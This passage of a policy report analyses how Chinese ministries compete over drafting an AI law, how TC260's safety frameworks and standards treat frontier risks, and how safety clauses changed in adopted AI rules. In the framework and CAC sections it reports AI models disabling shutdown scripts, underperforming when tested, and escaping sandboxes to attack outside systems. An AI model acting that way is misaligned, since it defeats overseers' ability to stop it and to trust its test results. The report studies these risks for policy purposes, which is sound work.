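The ministry set up its own science ethics committee in May 2023, according to an earlier issue of the Merits & Tree newsletter. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that the ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review on 3 April 2026. The draft, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other developers to have an ethics committee check that their technology would not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

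Such a review can happen during development, well before the CAC sees a product. But developers mostly review themselves. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Tech Ministry to Unveil AI Ethics Rules Soon as Next Month* (2025), Zeng Yi, a professor who helped draft the measures, had said the rules would let the government directly review companies' use of AI in sensitive areas.

MOST has lost influence. It coordinated the 2017 national AI development plan, in which the CAC had only a marginal role, but the Carnegie Endowment describes it as clearly secondary to the CAC after 2020. MOST led the general rules on science ethics review in 2023, yet it was listed fourth among the agencies on the draft AI ethics measures, after MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC. It has few dealings with companies once their products are on sale. Its remaining strengths are research funding and its role, since 2023, as the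 office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission.

The NDRC coordinates "AI Plus", the government's programme to spread AI through the economy, and supervises the National Data Administration, created in 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it can also review whether new regulations fit the government's economic policy, including their likely effect on business confidence. The NDRC could use such a review to object to a costly licence for frontier models, whichever ministry proposed it.

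The two security ministries have said the least about the law. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, who investigate cybercrime and enforce network-security rules, so it would probably care most about criminal misuse. The Ministry of State Security handles counter-intelligence, so it has reason to care about theft of Chinese models and foreign access to them. Both can act on such concerns without an AI law. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some staff of the developer DeepSeek have reportedly surrendered their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. Carnegie does not name the agency responsible.

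### Who would gain from a licence, a new regulator or mandatory testing

These interests matter because ministries compete over budgets and careers as well as policy. The Carnegie Endowment notes that budgets and careers depend partly on the order of signatures on major regulations and on which ministry coordinates them. The table lists inferences about how each ministry would fare under three possible provisions.

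| Ministry | Licence for frontier models | New central AI regulator | Mandatory testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Gains if it issues the licence, loses if another body does | Loses most, because the regulator could take over its filing system | Gains if the tests become part of filing |
| MIIT | Gains if its standards decide who qualifies | Loses some of its work on standards and ethics | Gains, because CAICT could run tests |
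| MOST | Gains if the licence covers research and training | Loses its remaining regulatory role | Gains little unless testing starts before a product exists |
| NDRC | Loses if approval slows the spread of AI | Gains if it supervises the regulator, otherwise loses influence | Mixed: tests cost companies money but could prevent incidents that set back adoption |
| Public Security | Gains if the police can inspect licence holders | Changes little | Gains a say in tests for cyberattacks |
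| State Security | Gains a say over foreign ties and model theft | Changes little | Gains little, unless the tests cover protection against theft |

Most of these bodies would gain or lose more from who holds the new power than from how strict it is. The CAC might resist a strict licence issued by a new office and support a weaker one it could issue itself. A clause dividing a frontier licence between the CAC and MIIT might satisfy both, but developers would then have two regulators with different ideas of what the licence was for.

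The NDRC's position on a central regulator is the hardest to predict. A strong new office would compete with its coordinating role. But the NDRC gained from an earlier reorganisation, when the National Data Administration took over some of the CAC's work on digital planning and came under the NDRC's supervision. It could gain again if the government also placed the National AI Office in the CASS draft under its supervision.

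Mandatory testing probably has the most potential supporters, because several ministries could take part without giving up an existing function. For the same reason, each would probably want its own tests. Cyber experts might test whether a model helps with hacking, and content officials might test whether it gives forbidden answers, while nobody is assigned to test whether it could resist being shut down. None of these ministries has an established regulatory programme for loss of control, so a clause on it has less natural support than a clause on cyberattacks.

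### Who has held the drafting role since 2023

The State Council did not name a lead ministry when it first listed a draft AI law in June 2023. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) described the law as part of an effort to regulate AI-generated content while promoting innovation. That description is not evidence that the CAC, which specialises in regulating content, was drafting the law.

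The best evidence of which ministry leads the drafting is still the 2024 reply to deputies in which the NPC's education and science committee named MOST. The committee deals directly with the drafters, so it was well placed to know. Since then, no one has publicly confirmed that MOST still leads or announced a handover.

In its plans for 2026, the Standing Committee left research and drafting on AI to unnamed "relevant parties", a phrase quoted by Legal Daily. This could mean one ministry, a team of several, or ministries working alongside the NPC's own committees.

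The Ministry of Justice is another candidate because, according to China Daily (2026), its duties include drafting some laws. It might be writing the AI law, managing a joint team or waiting for another ministry's text. Vice-Minister Wu Zeng's promise in May of faster work is consistent with all three.

The Ministry of Justice had probably not finished reviewing the draft AI law by September 2026. At a briefing that month, Li Mingzheng, another justice vice-minister, said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects so far that year, according to China.com.cn's *司法部：“十五五”时期持续加强重点领域、新兴领域、涉外领域制度供给* (2026). Li gave the Financial Law and the revised Road Traffic Safety Law as examples, both of which had gone to the Standing Committee. Li did not mention an AI law, which would have been an obvious example if the ministry had finished reviewing it.

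MOST was the lead ministry in 2024, the only year for which the evidence is firm. For late 2026, a joint team seems more likely than a single ministry because the law affects so many of them. The justice ministry and the NDRC set a recent precedent by jointly leading the drafting of the law to promote the private economy. The education and science committee's next report to the Standing Committee could settle the question, as could a State Council plan for 2027 that names a drafter.

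### What the NDRC's promises show

NDRC officials promised faster AI legislation at least three times between July and November 2026. Wang Ruomeng made the first promise on 7 July, at a Shanghai government press conference. Legislation came under the last of five aims for the AI industry, after innovation, applications, industrial cooperation and openness, according to a Sina News report, *国家发改委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026). The risks Wang listed were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, although the aim also included keeping AI under human control.

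On 31 July Jiang Yi, the NDRC's spokesman, promised to speed up work on the "AI Law". In TMTPost's summary, this promise again came after plans for innovation, applications and the wider industry. Jiang also promised to set up systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and to address AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

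Wang returned to the subject on 3 November at a press conference on new sources of growth, this time promising "foundational, comprehensive" legislation that would provide the main supports of a system of AI law. Caixin also reported a promise of further legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

Some evidence suggests that the NDRC has taken over the drafting. Its officials have spoken about the law repeatedly and in increasing detail, while MOST has been much less visible. Jiang used the name "AI Law", which the State Council had dropped from its plan in 2025. Wang spoke of first summing up China's experience of governing AI, a normal early step in drafting a law.

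But the November promise follows the State Council's plan for 2026, covering the same subjects in almost the same order. Wang's main additions were the word "foundational" and the image of beams and pillars. An official with no part in the drafting could have said nearly all of this after reading the plan.

Jiang's statement came the day after a Politburo meeting on the economy called for a better system of AI governance. Merits & Tree interpreted the promise of a faster AI law as a way of carrying out that decision. An economic planning ministry would normally explain such a decision at its next press conference, whether or not it was writing the law.

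Officials with no apparent drafting role make similar statements. In early November, Yang Xiangbin, who heads the justice ministry's bureau for public legal services, told a conference on international commercial law that AI legislation should move forward, according to Beijing News's *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026). His bureau deals with services such as lawyers and arbitration, so the remark doesn't suggest that it was drafting the AI law.

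The NDRC was also important in AI policy before it made these promises. It was listed second of the seven signatories to the 2023 generative AI rules, after the CAC, and the Carnegie Endowment treats that placement as a sign of the NDRC's rise. It was again listed second, after the CAC, on the 2026 measures for companion chatbots. Since the NDRC has been influential for several years, its promises are about what one would expect whether or not the lead has changed.

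The promises are good evidence that the NDRC has a substantial role, but weak evidence that it has replaced MOST. Neither Jiang nor Wang said the NDRC was drafting the law. If the NDRC later presented a draft for comment, or its head explained the bill at the first reading, that would be much stronger evidence.

The promises do show a change in how NDRC officials talk about risk. In November Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that a Chinese model had helped respond to an international one, according to a Sina News report, *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标准* (2026). Wang called on countries to develop safety standards together and to cooperate on vulnerability reporting, risk warnings and emergency response. These concerns are much closer to frontier safety than the risks listed in July. But cooperation between countries would not by itself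 oblige a Chinese developer to test a model.

### The stopgap rulebook of late 2025

On 1 December 2025, MLex's *China prepares stopgap AI rulebook amid caution over broad legislation* (2025) reported that China's "internet authorities", almost certainly the CAC, were considering an interim AI rulebook while the full law remained on hold. The rulebook would give the CAC another way to keep its position during the delay.

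An interim rulebook would have let the CAC bring scattered rules together without a vote in the legislature. Companies would have built their compliance systems around it, and later drafters might then have found it easier to copy the CAC's definitions and filing procedures than to replace them. But if the CAC had issued the rulebook as a departmental rule, the usual limits on licences and fines would have applied.

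A year later, no general rulebook of this kind appears in the public record. The new rules have been narrower. They include the companion-chatbot measures, which the CAC issued with four other bodies and which took effect on 15 July 2026. The officials may have dropped the idea, split it into separate rules or postponed it. The State Council's decision in May 2026 to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation would have weakened the case for a stopgap.

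Frontier AI safety requirements could also enter through the State Council's planned revision of its rules on internet information services, which MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) mentions. Those rules are an administrative regulation, so a revised version could impose heavier penalties than the CAC can on its own. There is no public sign that the revision covers frontier models. If it did, it would probably apply to services offered online but not to a model that a developer used only internally.

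### How ministries settle their differences

Most bargaining takes place before the public sees a draft, while the other ministries comment on the lead drafter's text and eventually countersign it. A ministry can delay the text by withholding its agreement, even if it cannot formally veto it. When a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments, the Legislation Law requires either a joint rule from those departments or a State Council regulation.

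When the Ministry of Justice reviews a bill, it tries to resolve any remaining disputes between ministries. It can propose wording, ask experts for an opinion and bring the ministries together. It has no AI programme of its own to defend, and its officials need a text that the State Council will approve, so they have a reason to prefer wording that every ministry can accept over wording that would work best in an emergency.

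If this fails, the dispute goes to State Council leaders or to a Party commission. The CAC and MOST have an advantage at this stage because they serve as the offices of the Party's cyberspace and science commissions, which gives each a direct channel to senior Party leaders. The Party's Central National Security Commission could also become involved in matters of national security. The Data Security Law already assigns the coordination of major data-security matters to the central leadership body for national security, and legislators could copy that arrangement for catastrophic AI risk.

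Senior leaders have limited time, however, so officials have good reason to settle most disputes themselves. The easiest way is to leave out whatever they disagree about. Ministries may object to a clause that names another ministry as the regulator of frontier models, but none of them loses anything yet if the clause refers to "relevant departments". Thresholds are just as easy to postpone, because a phrase such as "frontier models above a specified scale" lets each ministry expect to influence the number later.

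A law can be strong even if it is vague about the regulator. The Personal Information Protection Law gives the CAC a coordinating role and leaves much of the supervision to "relevant departments", but it sets clear duties and heavy fines, so companies knew what they had to do even where several authorities could enforce it. An AI law could do the same if it specified the hazards, tests and penalties and was vague only about which department would enforce it.

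Frontier safety suffers when drafters also leave the hazards and tests to be defined in later rules. Several departments may then have the power to define them, but none is required to act first. Each can say that a difficult subject, such as loss of control, belongs mainly to another. Because catastrophes are rare, these definitions could be missing for years without anyone outside government noticing.

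### One testing duty drafted by two ministries

The following clauses are invented to illustrate these pressures. Neither comes from a real draft. Suppose that the CAC and the NDRC each had to write a duty to test frontier models before release. The CAC might extend its existing filing system:

> Before offering a large model to the public, a provider shall carry out an *anquan* assessment in accordance with national standards and file the results with the State cyberspace department. Where a model does not meet the standards, the department shall order the provider to suspend the service until it has corrected the problem.

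The NDRC might start from the use of AI in industry:

> The State shall establish a system of graded testing that supports innovation and the wide application of frontier models. Before a frontier model enters large-scale use in key industries, its developer shall test it or entrust a qualified body to do so. Departments shall recognise one another's test results. The State Council's development and reform department shall, with the relevant departments, set the thresholds and list the key industries.

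The CAC's version has a clear enforcer and a strong remedy, the power to stop a service. But it applies when a provider launches a service for the public, so a developer could argue that it does not cover a model used only inside the company, or one whose weights it publishes for others to run. The requirements would also depend on national standards, which TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, could write with or without tests for dangerous capabilities.

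The NDRC's version would suit a hospital group or power company that wanted assurance before adopting a model. It would also spare developers from repeating tests for several ministries. But an attacker could misuse a model before it reached large-scale industrial use, and the clause has no penalty. A developer could release a dangerous model to the public and test it months later, when a bank or factory wanted to use it.

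Neither version mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If the two ministries then bargained over who would enforce the duty, the result might look like this:

> Providers of AI with a significant impact shall carry out *anquan* assessments in accordance with relevant State provisions. The State cyberspace department shall formulate specific measures together with the development and reform, industry, science, public security and other relevant departments.

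This text still contains a duty on developers, but it no longer includes the order to suspend a service, the recognition of test results or the reference to frontier models. Nearly everything that matters for catastrophic risk would depend on the later measures, and at least five departments would have to agree on them.

Adding one sentence to any of the three versions would make a large difference: "The assessment shall cover whether the model can give substantial help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and whether people can reliably stop it." The addition would not change any ministry's powers, so it would avoid the argument over who should regulate. Developers and the officials who promote their industry might still oppose it because of the cost of the tests, but that dispute would be about safety rather than ministries' powers.

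## How technical standards define frontier risk before the law does

Drafters who wanted to name catastrophic AI risks in a bill could borrow the wording from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. Since September 2024 it has published a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The framework is not binding, but it is the fullest official Chinese account of these risks.

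### How a voluntary standard gains force

TC260 works under the CAC's guidance, though an institute of the industry ministry runs its secretariat. To write the 2026 framework, it brought together the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, other research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the May 2026 meeting of WG9, the committee's newer working group on AI safety, and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

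Developers can help write the tests that their models would have to pass. They know best what tests can measure, but they also have a reason to prefer ones that their models already pass.

China's mandatory national standards have the prefix GB, and its recommended standards, which are voluntary, have the prefix GB/T. TC260's practice guides and the "group standards" of industry associations rank below both. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance explained that associations bring together security companies and their customers to write a group standard, which can later become an industry or national standard.

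A recommended standard can become compulsory in practice. The CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI describe the goals of its security assessments only broadly, such as upholding "core socialist values" and avoiding discrimination. A recommended standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these goals into criteria with numerical thresholds. A company could in theory ignore the standard, but it still needs the CAC to accept its filing.

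The framework could work in a similar way. In Guangming Online's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, even though it is not mandatory. If a law referred to national standards, TC260 could also tighten a legal duty by revising a standard, without a vote in the legislature.

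### What each edition of the framework added

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training sets. The 2025 edition described in more detail how the harm could arise, with extremists using weapons knowledge that a model had learned in training or could look up.

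On the other hazards, the editions changed more visibly.

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future risk that AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power | "Prevent loss of control" becomes a governance principle | Reported cases of models resisting shutdown and hiding abilities; concern about self-improvement |
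| Cyberattacks | AI that finds and exploits software flaws automatically | Remains among the misuse risks | A separate heading, including attacks that agents start on their own |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model spread to models built on it | Deliberate misuse of open models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot fix every copy |
| Managing risk | Filtering training data, tracing end uses, registering powerful systems | Grading of risks | Regulatory sandboxes and a risk-management framework for agents |

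The treatment of loss of control changed most. In 2024 TC260 presented it as something that might happen one day. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and some that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to stop a model and to trust the results of safety tests.

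They also warn in the preface that AI shows signs of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. They ask whether the speed and direction of progress could move beyond what people can foresee and control. The Party texts of 2024 to 2026 never mention such a possibility.

The new section on cyberattacks separates two threats that need different safeguards. In one, a person with little skill tells a model in plain language what to attack. In the other, an agent with a legitimate task decides by itself that an attack is the best way to finish it. A filter that refuses malicious requests might stop the first but would miss the second, which involves no malicious request.

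TC260 is more even-handed about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It also criticises closed models, because their developers alone design the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them. According to Guangming Online, the 2026 edition also prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open models. Those prohibitions are aimed at users and would do little about a dangerous model already in circulation. The government has not turned against open release since then. China introduced new export controls on AI in October, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

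In the 2026 edition's general principles, TC260 promises to study "consensus norms" for dealing with "catastrophic risks". The same paragraph makes innovation the first priority. Even if legislators copied this wording into a law, it would be a statement of principle on the report's four-level scale.

In 2024, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, and requiring safeguards throughout their life cycle. This was closer to a real duty, and with a numerical threshold it could have become a rule specifically for frontier developers. The main addition in version 2.0, a year later, was a grading scheme. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies, lists the scheme as one of two developments behind most of the changes in that version.

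The scheme grades risk by how intelligent a system is, where people use it and on what scale. This works well for a chatbot in a hospital. But a frontier model that only its developer's staff can use would score high on intelligence and low on scale, so its grade would depend on how regulators weighed the three factors.

### The CAC's warnings in September 2026

At a press conference on 1 September, two weeks before the new framework came out, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk (Guangming Online, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). The second was that models' growing abilities had brought "extreme loss of control" risks into view. Wang cited recent incidents at several technology giants in which agents escaped their sandboxes and attacked outside systems in real use.

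The CAC's description of loss of control as a present concern matters for legislation. Less than a year earlier, according to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Wang's warning about biology was milder. It came under the fourth risk, misuse, between harmful content and job losses. Wang said AI made it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to breaches of research ethics. That wording suggests misconduct by scientists more than terrorists making pathogens. A drafter working from it might write a clause on ethics review, which would do little to stop an attacker from using a publicly available model for help.

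The fifth risk was "technological hegemony" by certain countries. Under this heading, Wang complained that foreigners use false test reports to discredit other countries' models. If China required testing, it would therefore probably rely on Chinese laboratories and benchmarks, and officials might reject even correct foreign findings about a Chinese model.

On 15 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assesses the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of guarding against misuse and pointed to the framework published the day before, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). He did not mention any test that a model must pass.

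### Has any of this become a test?

TC260 has turned some of its work into more specific documents, but none of those below contains a pass mark for a catastrophic hazard.

| Document | Status | What it specifies | Link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 (April 2025) | Recommended standard that supports the CAC's assessments | Numerical criteria covering 31 risks | None of its five areas concerns weapons or loss of control |
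| Emergency-response guide (September 2025) | Practice guide | Ten types of incident, four levels of severity and steps for each phase | Includes AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Report on agents (2026) | Research report | 11 threats, with countermeasures | Limits on autonomy and ways to intervene |

The 31 risks fall under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The numerical thresholds are weaker evidence that regulators are willing to set standards based on capabilities than *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests. They limit bad answers to ordinary or provocative questions, whereas a capability test has to find out what a model can do when a skilled person tries hard to get help from it, and needs specialists in biology or hacking to design it.

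The emergency guide is a better starting point, because it tells providers to monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time and to prepare before anything goes wrong. But as AI Safety in China notes, the guide doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. The 90-page report on agents deals mainly with everyday failures such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, although its proposals for intervention reflect some concern about loss of control, according to AI Safety in China.

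Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CNR that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. All three are easier to test than a model's ability to help make a pathogen. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) also describes defences as still exploratory and testing as increasingly difficult.

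Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a plan in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The same system could handle dangerous-capability tests if TC260 wrote them. Without specific tests, the third parties would mostly verify that companies had followed their own procedures.

### Other sources of ideas for drafters

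The industry ministry (MIIT) can also influence standards through the AI standards committee it planned and through CAICT, which has done some of the most relevant measurement. The ministry wrote the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), the national guide to which AI standards China should develop, with the Party's cyberspace office and other bodies.

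In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, it rated two of them high risk, and one of its concerns was how often non-professionals could obtain complete attack code. AI Safety in China, describing what seem to be the same tests, reported that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. A drafter could fairly easily turn the attack-code measure into a requirement, since it has a clear user, a clear task and a success rate.

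The China AI Safety and Development Association, which is better known abroad, is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. When it launched in early 2025, its domestic role, its relationship to the government and whether it could test models were all unclear, according to AI Safety in China. Later that year, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned World AI Cooperation Organization would replace it as China's main body for international AI safety work. The association is therefore more useful to drafters as a source of expert contacts than as a future regulator.

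In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers. In July 2025, an updated version added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one.

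The commitments show that leading developers accept pre-release testing in principle, which would make it harder for them to argue that a legal duty to test is impossible to meet. But outsiders cannot check whether the companies keep these commitments. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and help with cyberattacks, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, but it did not publish the results. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI also reported a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 and curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, another Chinese model. A law could make such steps routine for all developers, including those that see no commercial benefit in them.

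The most specific Chinese thresholds come from outside government. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that sets two kinds of limit. A model that reaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and more oversight. If it crosses a "red line", its developer may have to restrict further development or release. The framework links one red line, lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, to named tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills. Linking a risk to specific tests is close to what a statute would need, although such tests can only approximate what an attacker could achieve in a real laboratory.

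Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives models a risk index based on their dangerous abilities and their safeguards. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

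The August result is worrying, but it came less than a month after Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, and a change in tests or scoring can move an index even if the models stay the same. A combined index can also rise either because models are becoming more capable or because safeguards are failing, and these call for different laws. Legislators might respond to more capable models by limiting access or release, and could respond to failing safeguards by setting minimum standards for them. The difference between misuse and loss of control in the first-quarter report is more useful for drafting laws, because it suggests that developers are doing the least about the hazard that is also the most poorly covered by existing rules.

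### Frontier safety policies through the emergency system

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose that regulators turn these ideas into duties by requiring tests for catastrophic risk and making every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy. Such a policy sets out in advance which safeguards apply to which dangerous capabilities. Many leading AI companies already have one.

For biological risk, a developer might promise in its safety plan to test each new model at set points during training and before release. The threshold might be that the model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen. If a test showed that a model had reached this threshold, the developer would have to protect the model's parameters better, restrict who could use it or delay its release, as the plan specified.

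The proposal fits the plan and the tests into a system Chinese officials already know. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then deal with the emergency itself, and finally repair the damage. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI uses the same four. Writing the plan would belong to the first phase, and running the tests to the second. The paper compares this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than fire escapes, which limit losses once a fire has started.

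The emergency system also provides a scale for defining a catastrophe. The paper sets the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan. Since February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post arguing for the same proposal, infers that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. The list doesn't establish this, because it gives no date or probability, and officials may add a hazard because it is new or because another plan mentions it.

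Foreign laws make it less unusual to require frontier safety policies from developers. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish these policies, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for something similar. A Chinese company that sells a frontier model in Europe may need much of the same documentation even if Chinese law doesn't require it.

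TC260's own framework documents two serious difficulties with testing. First, a model that can notice a test and hide its abilities may score below a threshold it has actually exceeded. Developers would need tests designed to detect this, and outside testers would need deep access to the model. Second, developers can't recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, so all the tests that matter would have to come before release.

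The third difficulty is deciding who sets the thresholds. If each developer chooses its own, a company under commercial pressure can set them so high that no model reaches them. The Shanghai framework's red lines could serve as a common minimum, but TC260 or a regulator would have to adopt them. The forum post calls frontier safety policies "well-validated", but no company has yet had to rely on one to stop a catastrophe. The argument for these policies is that they force a decision before a crisis, when delaying a release is still fairly easy.

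### Do standards prepare a law or replace it?

The framework has some features of a precursor to legislation. It gives officials shared terms for hazards that no binding rule defines, and the 2026 edition calls for "laws and regulations" as well as monitoring and emergency response. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that the 2025 edition could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The same regulator guides the standards committee and issues many of the binding rules, so concepts could move easily from the committee's documents into those rules.

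But standards also make it easier to put off a law. Geopolitechs argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without new binding rules. The foreign ministry could answer a question about biological weapons by pointing to a document that no company is obliged to follow. Each new edition shows activity, which can reduce the pressure to legislate even if nobody intends that.

The rules on generative AI suggest that real preparation involves both a binding duty and a way to test compliance. The CAC issued a duty on content in 2023, and TC260 followed in 2025 with a recommended national standard to make it testable. For catastrophic risk, the framework's description came first, in 2024, and after three editions there is still no duty or test that refers to it. This order is not necessarily worse, since regulators can't write a good test for a hazard they haven't defined. But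 the framework alone is unlikely to produce a duty, because the content standard was written to help enforce a duty the CAC had already issued.

So far, standards appear to be defining terms for a future law and partly substituting for its obligations. The substitution is partial because a developer that ignored a recommended test for loss of control would face consequences only if the CAC treated that test as part of its existing assessments.

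WG9 could narrow the gap before the legislature acts. If one of its national standards included a test of whether a model helps users with biological weapons, a bill could cite that standard, and ministries would no longer have to negotiate the technical details. Until then, developers could meet a duty to follow national standards by testing only for the 31 risks already listed.

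## What happened to safety provisions in AI rules already adopted

Standards can describe a danger in detail because they don't require anyone to act on it, so binding rules are better evidence of what officials will accept. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have published several AI rules first as drafts and then in final form, and comparing the versions shows which safety clauses they kept.

Drafters usually kept the central duties, such as assessing a service or stepping in when a user is at risk, but removed absolute standards, deadlines and fines. They tightened a few duties, mostly to protect children. None of these rules is mainly about catastrophic risk, and only one changed clause named anything close to a catastrophic hazard.

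### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final version in July with six other agencies, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The law firm Han Kun merged the two texts clause by clause in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). These are the main changes to the safety provisions:

| Subject | Draft (April 2023) | Final version (July 2023) |
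|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | Covered the development as well as the use of products for the public | Exempt unless the company offers a service to the public in China |
| Security assessment | Before any service for the public | Only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | "Ensure" that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
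| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, for example by retraining, with no deadline, and report it |
| Misuse by customers | Suspend or cut off users who break the law or offend public morals, for example by writing malware | Warn, restrict or cut off users who break the law, keep records and report them |
| Penalties where no law sets one | Suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no termination or fine |

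The exemption for research and in-house use matters most for frontier AI. In *平衡与发展* (2023), other lawyers at Han Kun wrote that it greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development. It also excludes from the measures any frontier model that its developer is still training or using only internally, even though such a model could already escape control. Earlier rules have a wider scope. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng point out that the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) apply to any service using generative AI, whether its customers are companies or the public.

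Malware was the closest the draft came to a catastrophic hazard. The draft listed it with spam and malicious posting, and required providers to suspend or cut off customers who engaged in any of them. The final version refers only to illegal activity and allows milder responses, such as a warning, but it also requires providers to report offending customers to the authorities.

Writing malware for an attack is already illegal, so the final duty probably still covers the most dangerous cases. It may even work better against a serious attacker, because a report can lead to a police investigation. But the final text no longer specifically requires developers to watch for malware, so a company could comply while looking mainly for fraud and forbidden content.

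The narrower assessment duty has had less effect than its wording suggests. Eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval by early September 2023, according to Sun and Zeng. By 1 November 2025, companies had filed 611 generative AI services and registered another 306 applications or functions, according to CAICT's *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* (2025). Merits & Tree reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on phones, including Apple's and Huawei's.

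Regulators could build this system quickly because they already had a compulsory algorithm register under the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many of that rule's other provisions were too vague to enforce, but the rule gave CAC staff practice dealing with AI companies and judging what information was useful. A modest filing requirement for frontier models could grow in a similar way.

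The final measures dropped the draft's fine, which was too small to deter a large developer. They punish violations mainly through existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators cannot fine a company, but they can warn or criticise it, order it to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend its service. If the CAC added a test for dangerous capabilities to the measures, it would probably have only these options to enforce it, because no existing law requires such a test.

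The drafters may have made some of this change to stay within their legal powers, since a departmental rule cannot create a penalty that closes a business. But ministries can create modest fines, so legal limits do not explain why the drafters removed the fine.

The final version also gave regulators some new options. Article 16 requires departments to write graded rules or guidelines for different kinds of generative AI, which the report's four-strength scale classes as a power to make rules. No department is known to have used it to create a category for dangerous capabilities. Article 19 requires companies under inspection to explain their training data and algorithms and to provide technical and data support. Under Article 23, providers must obtain a licence wherever a law or administrative regulation requires one, so a later law could introduce a licence for frontier models without any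 change to the measures.

### Why the drafters softened the measures

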